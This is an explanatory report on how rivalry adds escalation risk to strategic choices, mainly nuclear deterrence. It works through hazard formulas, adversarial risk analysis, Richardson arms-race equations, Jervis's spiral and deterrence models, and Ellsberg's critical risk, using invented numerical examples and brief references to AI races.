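# How rivalry adds escalation risk to strategic options, in nuclear deterrence and in AI races

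## What risk does a rivalry add to a strategic option?

A state choosing between two weapons programmes has to consider both the risk of accidents and how a rival might respond. A warhead can go off in a depot or a test can go badly wrong, and either would do harm even if the state had no enemies. But a state that wants new missiles usually has an armed rival, which will watch the programme, guess at its purpose and perhaps respond by building its own missiles, raising its alert level or, at worst, attacking. The programme with fewer accidents may be the one that frightens the rival more.

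A *strategic option* is any course of action open to a state, such as deploying a weapon, holding back, or speeding up an artificial intelligence (AI) programme. *Direct risk* is the chance of catastrophe from carrying out the option, whatever the rival does in response. *Competitive risk* is the added chance of catastrophe from continuing rivalry, including the rival's reactions to the option. Most thinking about competitive risk comes from the study of nuclear deterrence, and researchers have since applied parts of it to races to build advanced AI.

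The distinction between direct and competitive risk is not always clear. An explosion in a depot is a direct risk. A false warning that leads a state to launch its missiles is a competitive risk, because without a rival the state would have nobody to launch them at. An explosion that the rival mistakes for an attack is partly both. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that the US Congress ordered, sorts the routes to nuclear war into seven classes, including accidental war and war from misinformation, and warns that the classes can interact.

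The literature has no single name for competitive risk. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, refers to the "escalatory risk" of a policy option. *Modeling Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure* (Elder, 2021) uses "strategic deterrence risk" for the inability to prevent aggression or coercion that threatens a country's vital interests or survival. This covers more than catastrophe, because it includes successful blackmail as well as war.

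The closest parallel to the split between direct and competitive risk is the distinction between step risk and state risk, which comes from writing on threats to humanity as a whole. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a certain state and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk comes from moving into a new state. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives nuclear war as an example of a state risk and the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) as an example of a step risk. Competitive risk resembles state risk and direct risk resembles step risk, but only loosely, because state risks also include asteroid strikes, which are not a reaction to what a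 government builds. The split into direct and competitive risk is best treated as a way of explaining the risks, not as an established theory.

### The basic terms

*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. This definition comes from RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Forrest Morgan and colleagues wrote for the US Air Force. Because thresholds are a matter of perception, one government can believe that little has changed while the other believes the war has entered a new phase.

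*Inadvertent escalation* is escalation that results from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as crossing a threshold. Morgan and colleagues give an example from NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995. Planners sent Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence site purely because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before, took the strike for a major escalation. (Accidental escalation is something else, since there the act itself is a mistake, such as a bomb on the wrong target.)

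How much this matters is open to dispute. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt that wars simply happen to governments, but a weaker reason to think competitive risk is small, because a government can deliberately order a war in response to a move its rival thought it could get away with. Mazarr and colleagues cite General Douglas MacArthur's drive to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, in late 1950. China chose to enter the Korean War, and the Americans had badly miscalculated how it would respond.

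*Deterrence* means keeping a rival from acting by convincing it that the costs would exceed the gains. A state can do this by threatening punishment or by showing that an attack would fail. In a *security dilemma*, a term the German scholar John Herz introduced in 1950, steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. The same missile can both deter and alarm a rival, and theories of arms spirals are attempts to explain which effect is stronger.

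The *expected value* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no side would gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists use it to predict what a rival will do when its best move depends on what it expects the other side to do. The *annual hazard* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before.

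The condition at the end of the last definition matters because a first nuclear attack, and the reaction to it, would change the odds of another. For this reason, Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, argues against describing the likelihood of nuclear attack as a number of attacks per decade. He also insists that a likelihood means little without a time frame. Over enough years, a small constant annual risk approaches certainty. At an annual hazard of 0.5%, for instance, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% over 20 years and about 63% over 200.

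### Two programmes over twenty years

Let *d* be an option's direct risk, *h* the annual hazard of the rivalry under that option, and *T* the number of years that the rivalry lasts. To come through safely, the state must first get through the programme itself, which has probability 1 − *d*. It must then get through each year of rivalry, which has probability 1 − *h* per year and (1 − *h*)^*T* for all of them. Multiplying gives the chance that nothing terrible happens, and subtracting from one gives the chance that something does:

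P = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)^*T*

Suppose a state can build either of two missile forces. Option A puts a well-tested missile in fixed silos near the border. It is unlikely to cause an accident, but it threatens the rival's forces and is easy to hit, so each side has some reason to strike early in a crisis. Option B puts a newer missile on submarines. Accidents are more likely, but the rival cannot find the submarines and so has little to gain by attacking first. Suppose A has a direct risk of 2% and an annual hazard of 0.5%, and B has a direct risk of 5% and an annual hazard of 0.2%. These numbers are invented.

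Over 20 years, the total risk is about 11.3% for option A and about 8.7% for option B. Rivalry adds about 9.3 percentage points to A's direct risk but only about 3.7 to B's, so B is safer even though its direct risk is two and a half times as high as A's.

Now suppose that the submarines do nothing to calm the rival, so the hazard is 0.5% under both options. B's total risk rises to about 14.1%, and A is safer. A is safer at any other shared hazard too, because if *h* and *T* are the same for both options, so is the factor (1 − *h*)^*T*, and the option with the lower direct risk has the lower total risk. The rivalry can reverse this ranking if the choice of option changes the hazard.

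Whether it does reverse it depends on the length of the rivalry as well:

| Option | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (*d* = 2%, *h* = 0.5%) | 4.4% | 6.8% | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| B (*d* = 5%, *h* = 0.2%) | 5.9% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 14.0% |
| B with A's hazard (*d* = 5%, *h* = 0.5%) | 7.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 26.1% |
| Build neither (*d* = 0, *h* = 0.5%) | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 22.2% |

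A has a lower total risk than B for a little more than ten years, and a higher one after that, because the direct risk comes at the start while the benefit of a calmer rival builds up slowly. A government that looks ahead only to the next election would pick A, and would be right over that period. An option can also change *T*. If A somehow led to a settlement that ended the rivalry after ten years, its total risk would stop at 6.8%, which is lower than B's over twenty years.

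### Why doing nothing is also an option with a risk

In the example, "build neither" has zero direct risk, but over 20 years it is more dangerous than B. A state that holds back is still in the rivalry, which continues at its old hazard of 0.5%, so "build neither" is not a safe baseline.

It may even raise the hazard. Morgan and colleagues describe how a weapon can make escalation likelier by its presence or by its absence. Systems that look very threatening but are hard to defend make tempting targets; their example is the network of American military satellites. But a state without certain capabilities may invite the rival to escalate in ways that it cannot answer in proportion. If the rival uses chemical weapons, say, the state must either let a painful blow pass or reply with something much worse. In the invented example, if building neither force tempted the rival enough to lift the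 hazard from 0.5% to 0.7%, the 20-year risk would be about 13.1%, higher than under A. (The Air Force sponsored the study, and one of its recommendations is that the Air Force fill such gaps with new capabilities. The logic holds regardless, but the sponsor had an interest in the conclusion.)

A model that Elder, a retired Air Force general, built for a Pentagon office helps explain why the effect can go either way. In the model, a rival abandons restraint mainly because it perceives a need to act or because it expects to be better off after acting, even once the other side has responded. The perceived need grows with the threat the rival sees and with what it thinks it would lose by waiting, and shrinks with whatever it gains from restraint. The expected advantage grows if the rival's move is likely to succeed and the response looks bearable. A menacing new weapon can therefore increase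 the perceived need while reducing the expected advantage, and holding back can do the reverse. Judging which change is bigger requires knowledge of the particular rival, because the structure of the model doesn't settle it.

Delay carries a similar risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that if superintelligence arrives later, the world spends more years exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. The extra years may also reduce the direct risk, so this doesn't show that haste is wise, but the comparison should include waiting as an option with its own *d*, *h* and *T*.

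### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the yearly chances together is valid only if the years are independent, meaning that surviving one year doesn't change the chance of surviving the next. Real rivalries have long calm periods and short, dangerous crises, and a crisis may leave leaders more careful or more suspicious. An analyst who can specify how the hazard changes over time can simply replace (1 − *h*)^*T* with the product of a separate term for each year. Links between direct and competitive risk are harder to handle. If an accident in the programme might itself set off a war, *d* and *h* are no longer separate quantities, and the formula doesn't account for the connection.

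It also counts every catastrophe as an equal loss. The option with the lowest P then has the best expected value, provided the options have the same costs and other benefits. If the losses differ, they need separate weights. In the example, B remains the better option over 20 years unless a catastrophe in the programme would be more than about 1.9 times as bad as a war. One would normally expect the war to be worse, which favours B still more. Scouras objects to multiplying likelihood by consequences for nuclear war, because the product can be the same for an unlikely, enormous disaster and a likelier, smaller one. He is right that a government may want to treat the two differently, and a sensible analyst would report the probabilities and losses alongside any product.

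The most doubtful assumption is that anyone knows *h*. A state that thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% might use the average, 0.5%, in the formula. Over 20 years the error is small, with a risk from the rivalry alone of 9.5% instead of the correct 9.3%. Over 200 years, however, the formula gives 63% instead of 51%. It overestimates the risk because a rivalry that has stayed peaceful for a century is probably one of the safer ones, and using a fixed average leaves this out.

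Mazarr and colleagues argue that escalatory risk is too subjective and nonlinear for any single number to capture. Estimates of the annual hazard exist but vary widely. The National Academies are sceptical about estimates of the overall risk of nuclear war, because there is little direct evidence and rivals adapt, but they see more use in assessing how risk varies between options.

The arithmetic partly supports that view. Over 20 years, B beats A if it lowers the annual hazard by about 0.16 percentage points or more, and this figure barely changes whether the hazard under A is 0.5% or 2%. The state therefore needs to know how much the choice of missile changes the danger, not how dangerous the rivalry is overall. But 0.16 points a year amounts to one catastrophe in a little over 600 years. No historical record is long enough to reveal a difference that small, so the case for B has to rest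 on reasoning about how the rival would react.

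## How does the rival's reaction change the value of an option?

An analyst can treat the rival's behaviour as a chance event, like the weather, and give each reaction a fixed probability. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the rival as a decision-maker whose choice depends on what the state does.

The choice between silos and submarines depended on whether the submarines would calm the rival. An analyst who uses fixed probabilities has to assume the answer. To work it out, she has to consider how an attack would look from the rival's side.

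### A decision tree with one decision-maker

Edmunds, Garrett and Wuest (2018), in *Decision Trees for Analysis of Strategies to Deter Limited Nuclear Use*, combined the two treatments in a model for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two imaginary nuclear powers, Red and Blue, are in conflict over the territory of a Blue ally that borders Red. Only Red makes decisions. Blue's replies are chance events, with probabilities that represent what Red expects Blue to do. The purpose is to find how Blue could arrange its forces and policies beforehand to deter Red from attacking or using nuclear weapons.

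Red first chooses whether to mobilise. Blue responds with full mobilisation (probability 0.1), partial mobilisation (0.6) or none (0.3). Red then attacks or backs down. Against a fully mobilised Blue, an attack breaks through with probability 0.3 and otherwise stalls. After a breakthrough, Blue may use a tactical nuclear weapon (0.01), send more conventional forces (0.6) or give up (0.39), so Red's chance of a quick victory is 0.3 × 0.39, or about 12%. If the attack stalls, Red can send more troops, use a tactical nuclear weapon or withdraw. Some branches end with Red deciding whether to fire a second nuclear weapon and risk a much larger nuclear war.

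To measure how bad each of these endings is for Red, Edmunds and colleagues asked a deterrence expert, Jacek Durkalec, to answer as Red's leader would. He judged a moderate loss of credibility at home to be as bad as 12,500 military casualties, and risking nuclear escalation to be as bad as 30,000. His answers gave weights of 0.571 for casualties, 0.171 for the risk of escalation, 0.143 for credibility at home and 0.114 for credibility abroad. Red begins the conflict with some credibility already lost, and by these weights staying at home is as bad for it as 7,500 casualties, which gives it a reason to consider an attack. The software then works backwards from the endings and picks the choice with the lowest expected loss at each of Red's decisions.

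Most of the results come from changing the inputs and solving the tree again, a method called sensitivity analysis. If Red gives no weight to the risk of escalation, a stalled Red uses a nuclear weapon under some combinations of the other weights, but it does so under none if the weight on escalation is 0.25. Red is also more inclined to use a nuclear weapon late in the conflict, when Blue has sent reinforcements and stopped an advance that had been succeeding.

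Edmunds and colleagues then tried different policies for Blue at that late stage and counted the combinations of weights for which each of Red's choices was best. When Blue promised not to use nuclear weapons first, the share of combinations in which Red sent more troops rose by about 8%, and the share in which it backed down fell by as much. When Blue had no nuclear weapons, the shift was about 12%. When Blue had only submarine-launched ballistic missiles, the shift was about 9% in the opposite direction, probably because these missiles are very likely to reach their targets. None of the three changes affected the share in which Red used a nuclear weapon.

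These shares are not probabilities of war, because the method counts every combination of weights equally, even implausible ones. Edmunds and colleagues also consider the weights the most speculative part of the model.

The result on no first use also depends on how the tree is built. In this model, Blue never attacks unless Red attacks first, so Red has nothing to fear from waiting and Blue's promise cannot reassure it. The promise can only reduce what Red risks by attacking. A Red that feared a first strike might well react differently, but the tree does not include that case.

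Blue's probabilities are fixed, so it makes no choices and also can't adapt to a change in its own policy. To represent no first use, Edmunds and colleagues set the probability of Blue's first use to zero and left the unrelated numbers as they were. A real government that gave up the option might station more troops near the border, which would change Red's chances of a breakthrough. The tree is useful for exploring how a greedy Red would respond to a given Blue, but it can't show how two governments would adjust to each other.

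### Deriving the rival's choice

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, proposed a method for calculating the probability of a hostile act instead of asking an expert for it. An analyst advising one side models the decision from the rival's point of view. She doesn't know exactly what the rival values or how it rates its chances, so she gives each a range of possible values and says how likely they are. A computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges and finds the rival's best choice for each. The analyst takes the share of draws in which attacking is the rival's best choice as the probability of an attack, and uses it to find the option with the highest expected value for her own side.

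*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) gives a very simple model of a rival's decision to attack. It scores the rival's best outcome, a successful attack, as 1 and its worst, a failed attack, as 0, with the status quo somewhere in between. A rival that maximises expected value will attack if its chance of success is higher than the value it puts on the status quo.

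Suppose an analyst thinks that the rival values the status quo at somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and that it puts its chance of success at between 0.2 and 0.6, with every value in each range equally likely. The midpoints are 0.6 and 0.4, so someone who used only the midpoints would predict that the rival never attacks. But the ranges overlap, and the rival attacks in 12.5% of cases. Now suppose the state adds a new weapon that makes an attack harder but may also make the status quo worse for the rival. The numbers are again invented:

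| Effect of the new weapon | Value of the status quo to the rival | Rival's chance of success | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon added | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 12.5% |
| Attack is harder | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.1% |
| Attack is harder, status quo is somewhat worse | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Attack is harder, status quo is much worse | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 28.1% |

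The weapon reduces the rival's chance of success by the same amount each time, but it can make an attack a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. Elder's model has the same two factors, a perceived need to act and an expected advantage from acting. Here each factor has its own number, which an analyst can debate separately.

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, work through a fuller example. The American government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights, without knowing whether terrorists will attempt a hijacking. It thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces a group able to analyse the government's decision, and a 20% chance that it faces one it knows less about. In 10,000 simulated cases for each, the first group attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39% of the time. The overall probability of an attempt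 is therefore 75%. The expected value of using marshals is 74.0 on the government's scale, compared with 45.9 for not using them.

The figure of 0.75 is less exact than it sounds because it rests on many guesses about what terrorists want. But given the government's own values, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so the guesses would have to be badly wrong to change the decision.

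The marshals are undercover, so the terrorists can't tell whether they are on board, and the same probability of attack applies to both options. If the marshals wore uniforms, the analyst would need separate probabilities of attack for flights with and without them. Most choices between weapons are closer to the uniformed case, because a rival can usually see, at least roughly, what a state is building.

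The method can also model a rival that doesn't reason perfectly. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) separates uncertainty about how events will turn out, about what the rival wants and believes, and about how the rival makes decisions. An analyst might give a one-third chance each to a rival that looks for an equilibrium, one that thinks one step ahead, and one that doesn't think strategically. This seems sensible for governments, whose decisions may come from habit or a quarrel between ministries, but it adds more numbers that nobody can check.

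Banks and colleagues list applications including convoy routes, piracy and cybersecurity. *Multipolar Security Cooperation Planning* (Caballero, Gharst and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to rivalry between states, where the United States and its competitors offer military assistance to the same countries. This is closer to the subject of this report, but choosing between offers of help is a much less serious decision than choosing whether to start a war.

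### Beliefs about beliefs

The best-known objection to this approach is that the reasoning never ends. To predict the rival, the analyst has to know what the rival expects her side to do, but a clever rival will base its expectations on what it thinks her side expects of it, and so on. In *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Wang (2011) quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson, who argued in 1991 that following this chain leads the analyst back to the problem she started with. Myerson concluded that she has to solve both sides' decisions together, as game theory does.

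Game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming *common knowledge*. Under this assumption, each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least the probability of each possible set of them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for opponents who try to conceal information from each other. They prefer to follow the chain of beliefs as far as the available intelligence allows. At the last step, the analyst uses a distribution that assumes nothing in particular, such as one that makes every probability of attack equally likely, and then checks whether changing it would change the recommendation.

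Some evidence suggests that a short chain of reasoning is enough. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely go beyond two levels of reasoning, except in highly structured games such as chess. A person at the first level thinks the opponent isn't strategising, and a person at the second level thinks the opponent is at the first. This may not hold for a defence ministry with a staff of analysts.

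Wang prefers mirroring, in which the analyst imitates the rival's analysis, taking into account that the rival is also imitating hers. The analyst then looks for beliefs on both sides that are consistent with each other. This stops the regress without requiring common knowledge, but Myerson is still partly right, since the analyst ends up solving both sides' problems together.

The objection is much weaker when the rival can see what the state has done. A rival that watches missiles going into silos doesn't have to guess whether the state will build them. Banks and colleagues show that if one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding, adversarial risk analysis and the standard game-theoretic treatment of uncertain opponents recommend the same choice, though the two methods differ in how the analyst gets her probabilities.

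But the rival may see the missiles and still not know what they are for. Rios and Rios Insua consider a defender who knows where its weak points are, and an attacker who tries to infer them from where the defender puts its protection. Similarly, the rival tries to infer a government's character and intentions from its new missile force. The government, knowing this, may choose its weapons partly for the impression they make, so each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs matter again.

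### When both sides keep reacting

These methods mostly deal with one move and one reply, but an arms race can go on for decades. The British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described the process with two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The constants *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly each state's existing arms, with their cost, hold back further growth. Finally, *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even if its neighbour had no weapons. (This *h* has nothing to do with the annual hazard.)

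Arms levels stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

This balance is stable if *ab* > *kl*, meaning restraint is stronger than reaction. If *kl* > *ab*, each round of building provokes a larger one and arms grow without limit.

Below that limit, stronger reactions still lead to much higher arms levels. Let *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* all equal 1. If *k* and *l* are both 0.5, each side settles at an arms level of 2. If they are both 0.9, each settles at 10, even though the two states' grievances and costs are the same as before.

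Now suppose the first state adopts a permanently more ambitious programme, so that *g* rises from 1 to 2. With the weaker reactions, it settles at about 3.3 and its rival at about 2.7. With the stronger reactions, they settle at about 15.3 and 14.7. So when reactions are stronger, the programme gives the state a smaller lead (about 0.5 instead of 0.7) and raises the combined arms level by 10 instead of 2. A single extra purchase would have no lasting effect, because it would leave the constants unchanged and both sides would drift back to the old balance.

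The equations give only the arms levels *x* and *y*. To estimate the annual probability of war, an analyst would need a further rule relating it to those levels. The probability may not rise with the quantity of arms. Two states with ten submarines each may be safer than two states with two exposed missile silos each, and large forces may also deter attack. Researchers disagree about whether arms races make war more likely, so any rule linking arms to war needs its own evidence.

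The states in Richardson's model also react mechanically. The constant *k* is the same whether the other side is arming out of fear or preparing an invasion, and neither government looks ahead to where the race is going. A state choosing a strategy has to consider its rival's motives, because they affect whether a build-up makes it safer.

### Fearful and aggressive rivals

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how a rival responds to strength. In the *spiral model*, the rival mainly wants to be safe, so it sees a build-up as a threat and builds up in turn, or even attacks if it believes waiting would be worse. In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to gain something at the other side's expense. A build-up restrains it, and holding back encourages it to try for that gain. Jervis saw a spiral in the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War, while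 Nazi Germany is the usual example of a state that reassurance would not have satisfied.

A government rarely knows which kind of rival it faces, so the value of a build-up depends on the probability it gives to each. Suppose that the annual hazard is as follows, again with invented numbers:

| | Fearful rival | Aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Build up | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Hold back | 0.2% | 1.0% |

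Building up adds 0.4 percentage points to the hazard if the rival is fearful and removes 0.6 if it is aggressive. Averaging over the two types gives the chance of war over 20 years:

| Probability that the rival is fearful | Build up | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| 70% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 11.0% | 5.4% |

The two options are equally safe when the probability that the rival is fearful is about 59%. Two advisers could therefore agree on how the weapons would affect each kind of rival and still recommend opposite policies, because one puts that probability at 50% and the other at 70%.

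Learning the rival's type can reduce risk more than choosing the better of the two options without knowing it. If the rival is equally likely to be fearful or aggressive, the state does best to build up, which reduces the 20-year risk from 11.1% to 9.5%. If the state could learn the rival's type first, it would hold back against a fearful rival and build up against an aggressive one, and its average risk would be 5.8%.

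The most obvious evidence, a rival's own build-up, does little to show whether the rival is fearful or aggressive, because either type may arm in response to a build-up. Suppose a fearful rival would do so 80% of the time and an aggressive one 90% of the time. A government that started at even odds and saw the rival arming should lower its probability of a fearful rival only from 50% to 47%. A government that takes every new enemy missile as proof of aggression overreacts, and its own response will then give the rival more reason for fear.

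A better-designed option may avoid some of this difficulty. A force that deterred an aggressive rival as well as the build-up does, but alarmed a fearful one no more than holding back, would also have a 20-year risk of 5.8% at even odds, so the state would get the full benefit of knowing the rival's type without having to know it. This is the argument for weapons that are plainly defensive, or that are hard to destroy but can't destroy the other side's forces. Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest when defence had the advantage over attack and states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. His critics reply that armies can use most weapons for either purpose. If they are right, few options will be as harmless as their builders intend, and the government will still have to judge the rival's motives.

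Dividing rivals into two types is also a simplification. A government can be both frightened and greedy, and years of threats may turn a merely frightened state into one that wants to overthrow the existing order. The probability in the left-hand column would then depend on which option is chosen.

### Competition below open war

Rivals have many options between peace and attack, such as harassing each other's ships, sponsoring armed groups or interfering in elections. Military writers call this range the grey zone. Albert (2025), in *Decision-making in the shadow of strategic competition costs*, studied it with a two-stage game. In each stage, both players choose at the same time how aggressively to act. Her simulations point to two ways of managing the competition: changing a player's chance of winning a confrontation and changing the cost of its actions. If the cost of more aggressive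 actions rises relative to that of less aggressive ones, players have an incentive to choose the milder actions even when their chances of winning are higher.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference between the penalties for two moves matters. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to a rival. An aggressive move wins 70% of the time and carries a penalty of 15, while a milder move wins 50% of the time and carries a penalty of 5. The rival prefers the aggressive move, which is worth 55 on average, compared with 45 for the milder one. If the penalty for the aggressive move rises to 30, its value falls to 40 and the rival prefers the milder move. It would still do so if the aggressive move's chance of winning rose to 74%. But if both penalties rise by 15, the rival still prefers the aggressive move, so punishing every provocation equally harshly gives it no reason to choose a smaller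 one.

Albert's result suggests that, besides building up or holding back, a state can influence a rival by leaving it some tolerable ways to compete and making the most dangerous ones unattractive. However, the result comes from simulated players who respond to incentives as the model specifies, and it is less clear that governments would.

Human players have tended to put off the risk instead. *Shadow Risk*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes 20 crisis simulations held in 2021. Every team playing the United States faced an imaginary Chinese grey-zone campaign and preferred long-term measures, such as selling more arms abroad and repositioning American forces, to dealing with the immediate crisis. These measures may have seemed safe at the time, but a fearful rival answers this kind of build-up with its own, so much of the harm could come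 later than a two-stage game would cover.

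## How do crisis models represent mutual fear and loss of control?

In a crisis, rival leaders may have only hours or minutes to decide whether to use forces built up over years. A leader might attack for fear of being attacked first. War could also begin without anyone choosing it, after both sides have taken risks in the hope that the other would back down. Analysts have mostly modelled these two dangers separately.

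### Strike or wait

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) models the decision to attack out of fear. In the model, a leader can launch an all-out nuclear attack or wait, and doesn't know which the rival will do.

Let *W* and *S* be the values of waiting and striking if the rival waits, and *W′* and *S′* their values if the rival strikes. If the rival strikes with probability *p*, waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*W* + *pW′* on average, and striking is worth (1 − *p*)*S* + *pS′*. A needless attack costs the leader *W* − *S*. An attack on a rival that was about to strike saves him *S′* − *W′*. Setting the two averages equal gives the probability at which he is indifferent:

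*p*\* = (*W* − *S*)/[(*W* − *S*) + (*S′* − *W′*)]

Ellsberg called this the *critical risk*. Below it the leader does better to wait, and above it he does better to strike. (In Ellsberg's paper, striking has the same value whatever the rival does, so *S* = *S′*. Separating the two allows for the case in which both sides launch at about the same time.)

Suppose that a state values peace at 0 and being struck while waiting at −100. It values striking at −60 if the rival waits and −80 if the rival strikes too. The critical risk is then 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75. If the state buys a weapon that can destroy more of the rival's missiles before launch, the value of striking rises to −40 if the rival waits and −60 if the rival strikes too. The weapon reduces the state's losses in any war where it strikes, but it also lowers the critical risk to 40/(40 + 40), or 0.5.

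The difference could matter when there is a false alarm. Suppose that, in a severe crisis, the leader thinks there is a 2% chance of an attack that night. His radar would detect 99% of real attacks, but it also gives a false alarm on 1% of nights without one. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack rises to about 67%. He would wait if he had the old forces, but with the new weapon he strikes, despite a one-in-three chance that no attack is coming. Ellsberg worried about this kind of case and pointed out that any warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signals.

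A leader who is doing badly without a nuclear war also has less reason to wait. Ellsberg's examples include losses in a limited war, allies leaving and uprisings at home. If such troubles lower *W* from 0 to −20, the critical risk falls from 0.75 to about 0.67 with the old forces, and from 0.5 to about 0.33 with the new weapon.

The state's choice of weapon affects the rival's critical risk as well. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. They would add only a little to the damage the Soviet Union suffered if it struck first, because a surprise attack could destroy most of them. But they would add a lot to the damage it suffered if it waited and the United States struck. The table gives invented values for a rival that starts with the payoffs above, with peace worth 0 throughout:

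| The state's forces | Rival strikes, state waits | Both strike | Rival waits, state strikes | Rival's critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing forces | −60 | −80 | −100 | 0.75 |
| Exposed missiles added | −62 | −82 | −130 | 0.56 |
| Submarines replace exposed missiles | −90 | −95 | −100 | 0.95 |

The exposed missiles slightly improve deterrence in the narrow sense of making an attack worse for the rival (−62 instead of −60). Ellsberg argued that they also make waiting more dangerous. They would lower the American critical risk too, by making an American first strike more attractive, and Soviet leaders could see that. Soviet leaders would therefore have a lower threshold for attacking and a stronger expectation of being attacked. Submarines raise the threshold because attacking first does little to reduce retaliation, so the annual hazard may well be lower with submarines than with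 silos.

### Fear that feeds on itself

The rival is making the same calculation, so *p* depends on what the rival believes about the state. Schelling (1980) called this problem "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

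How far such fear can grow depends on the governments' critical risks. Suppose each government thinks there is a 2% chance that the other will attack whatever happens. If the other is not that kind of government, it has a critical risk that outsiders can't observe and that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2. (A value above 1 means that the government would wait even if it were certain of being attacked.) A 2% fear of attack exceeds the critical risk of 1% of these governments, which would therefore strike, so the total chance of an attack is about 3%. Each government can work this out, and a 3% fear makes a few more strike. The process settles at about 3.9%, roughly double the original danger.

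If weapons better suited to a first strike narrow the range to between 0 and 1.2, the same 2% grows to about 11%. If the range is 0 to 1, so that every government would strike if it were sure enough of being attacked, the process continues until both sides are certain of an attack. These results are consistent with Ellsberg's suspicion that reciprocal fear matters most when both critical risks are low.

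Real leaders may stop at the two levels of reasoning that Banks and colleagues described. With the range of 0 to 1.2, two further rounds raise the fear to only about 5%, rather than 11%. But visible actions can raise it further. If a government disperses its bombers to protect them, the other side sees the same move it would see before an attack, and its response gives the first government new grounds for fear. This resembles Jervis's spiral model, except that it can happen in hours and with the weapons both sides already have.

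### An index for comparing forces

Ellsberg left users of the model to judge the payoffs themselves. In the 1980s, RAND analysts began to calculate them from each side's forces. In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler defined *first-strike stability* as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the forces on both sides give the other a motive to launch the first nuclear strike. To measure it, an analyst compares how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it were struck first.

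Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, worked through a version for two equal forces at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Let *D*₁ be the damage to the side that strikes first and *D*₂ the damage to the side it attacks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A leader dislikes damage to his own country and also, with some weight *L*, dislikes failing to damage the rival. The costs of going first and second are

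*C*₁ = [*D*₁ + *L*(1 − *D*₂)]/(1 + *L*) and *C*₂ = [*D*₂ + *L*(1 − *D*₁)]/(1 + *L*)

and the index is *C*₁/*C*₂. An index of 1 means that going first brings no advantage, and a lower index means a stronger incentive to go first. If the two forces differ, each side has its own ratio, and multiplying the ratios gives one figure for the pair.

The index is closely related to critical risk. Suppose peace brings no loss and striking brings a loss of *C*₁ whatever the rival does. A leader who waits, and who thinks the chance of being attacked is *p*, expects to lose *pC*₂, so he should strike only if *p* is greater than *C*₁/*C*₂. Under these assumptions, a leader with an index of 0.6 would attack if he thought the chance of being attacked was above 60%. The index leaves out the chance that peace itself is going badly, which Ellsberg's *W* can represent.

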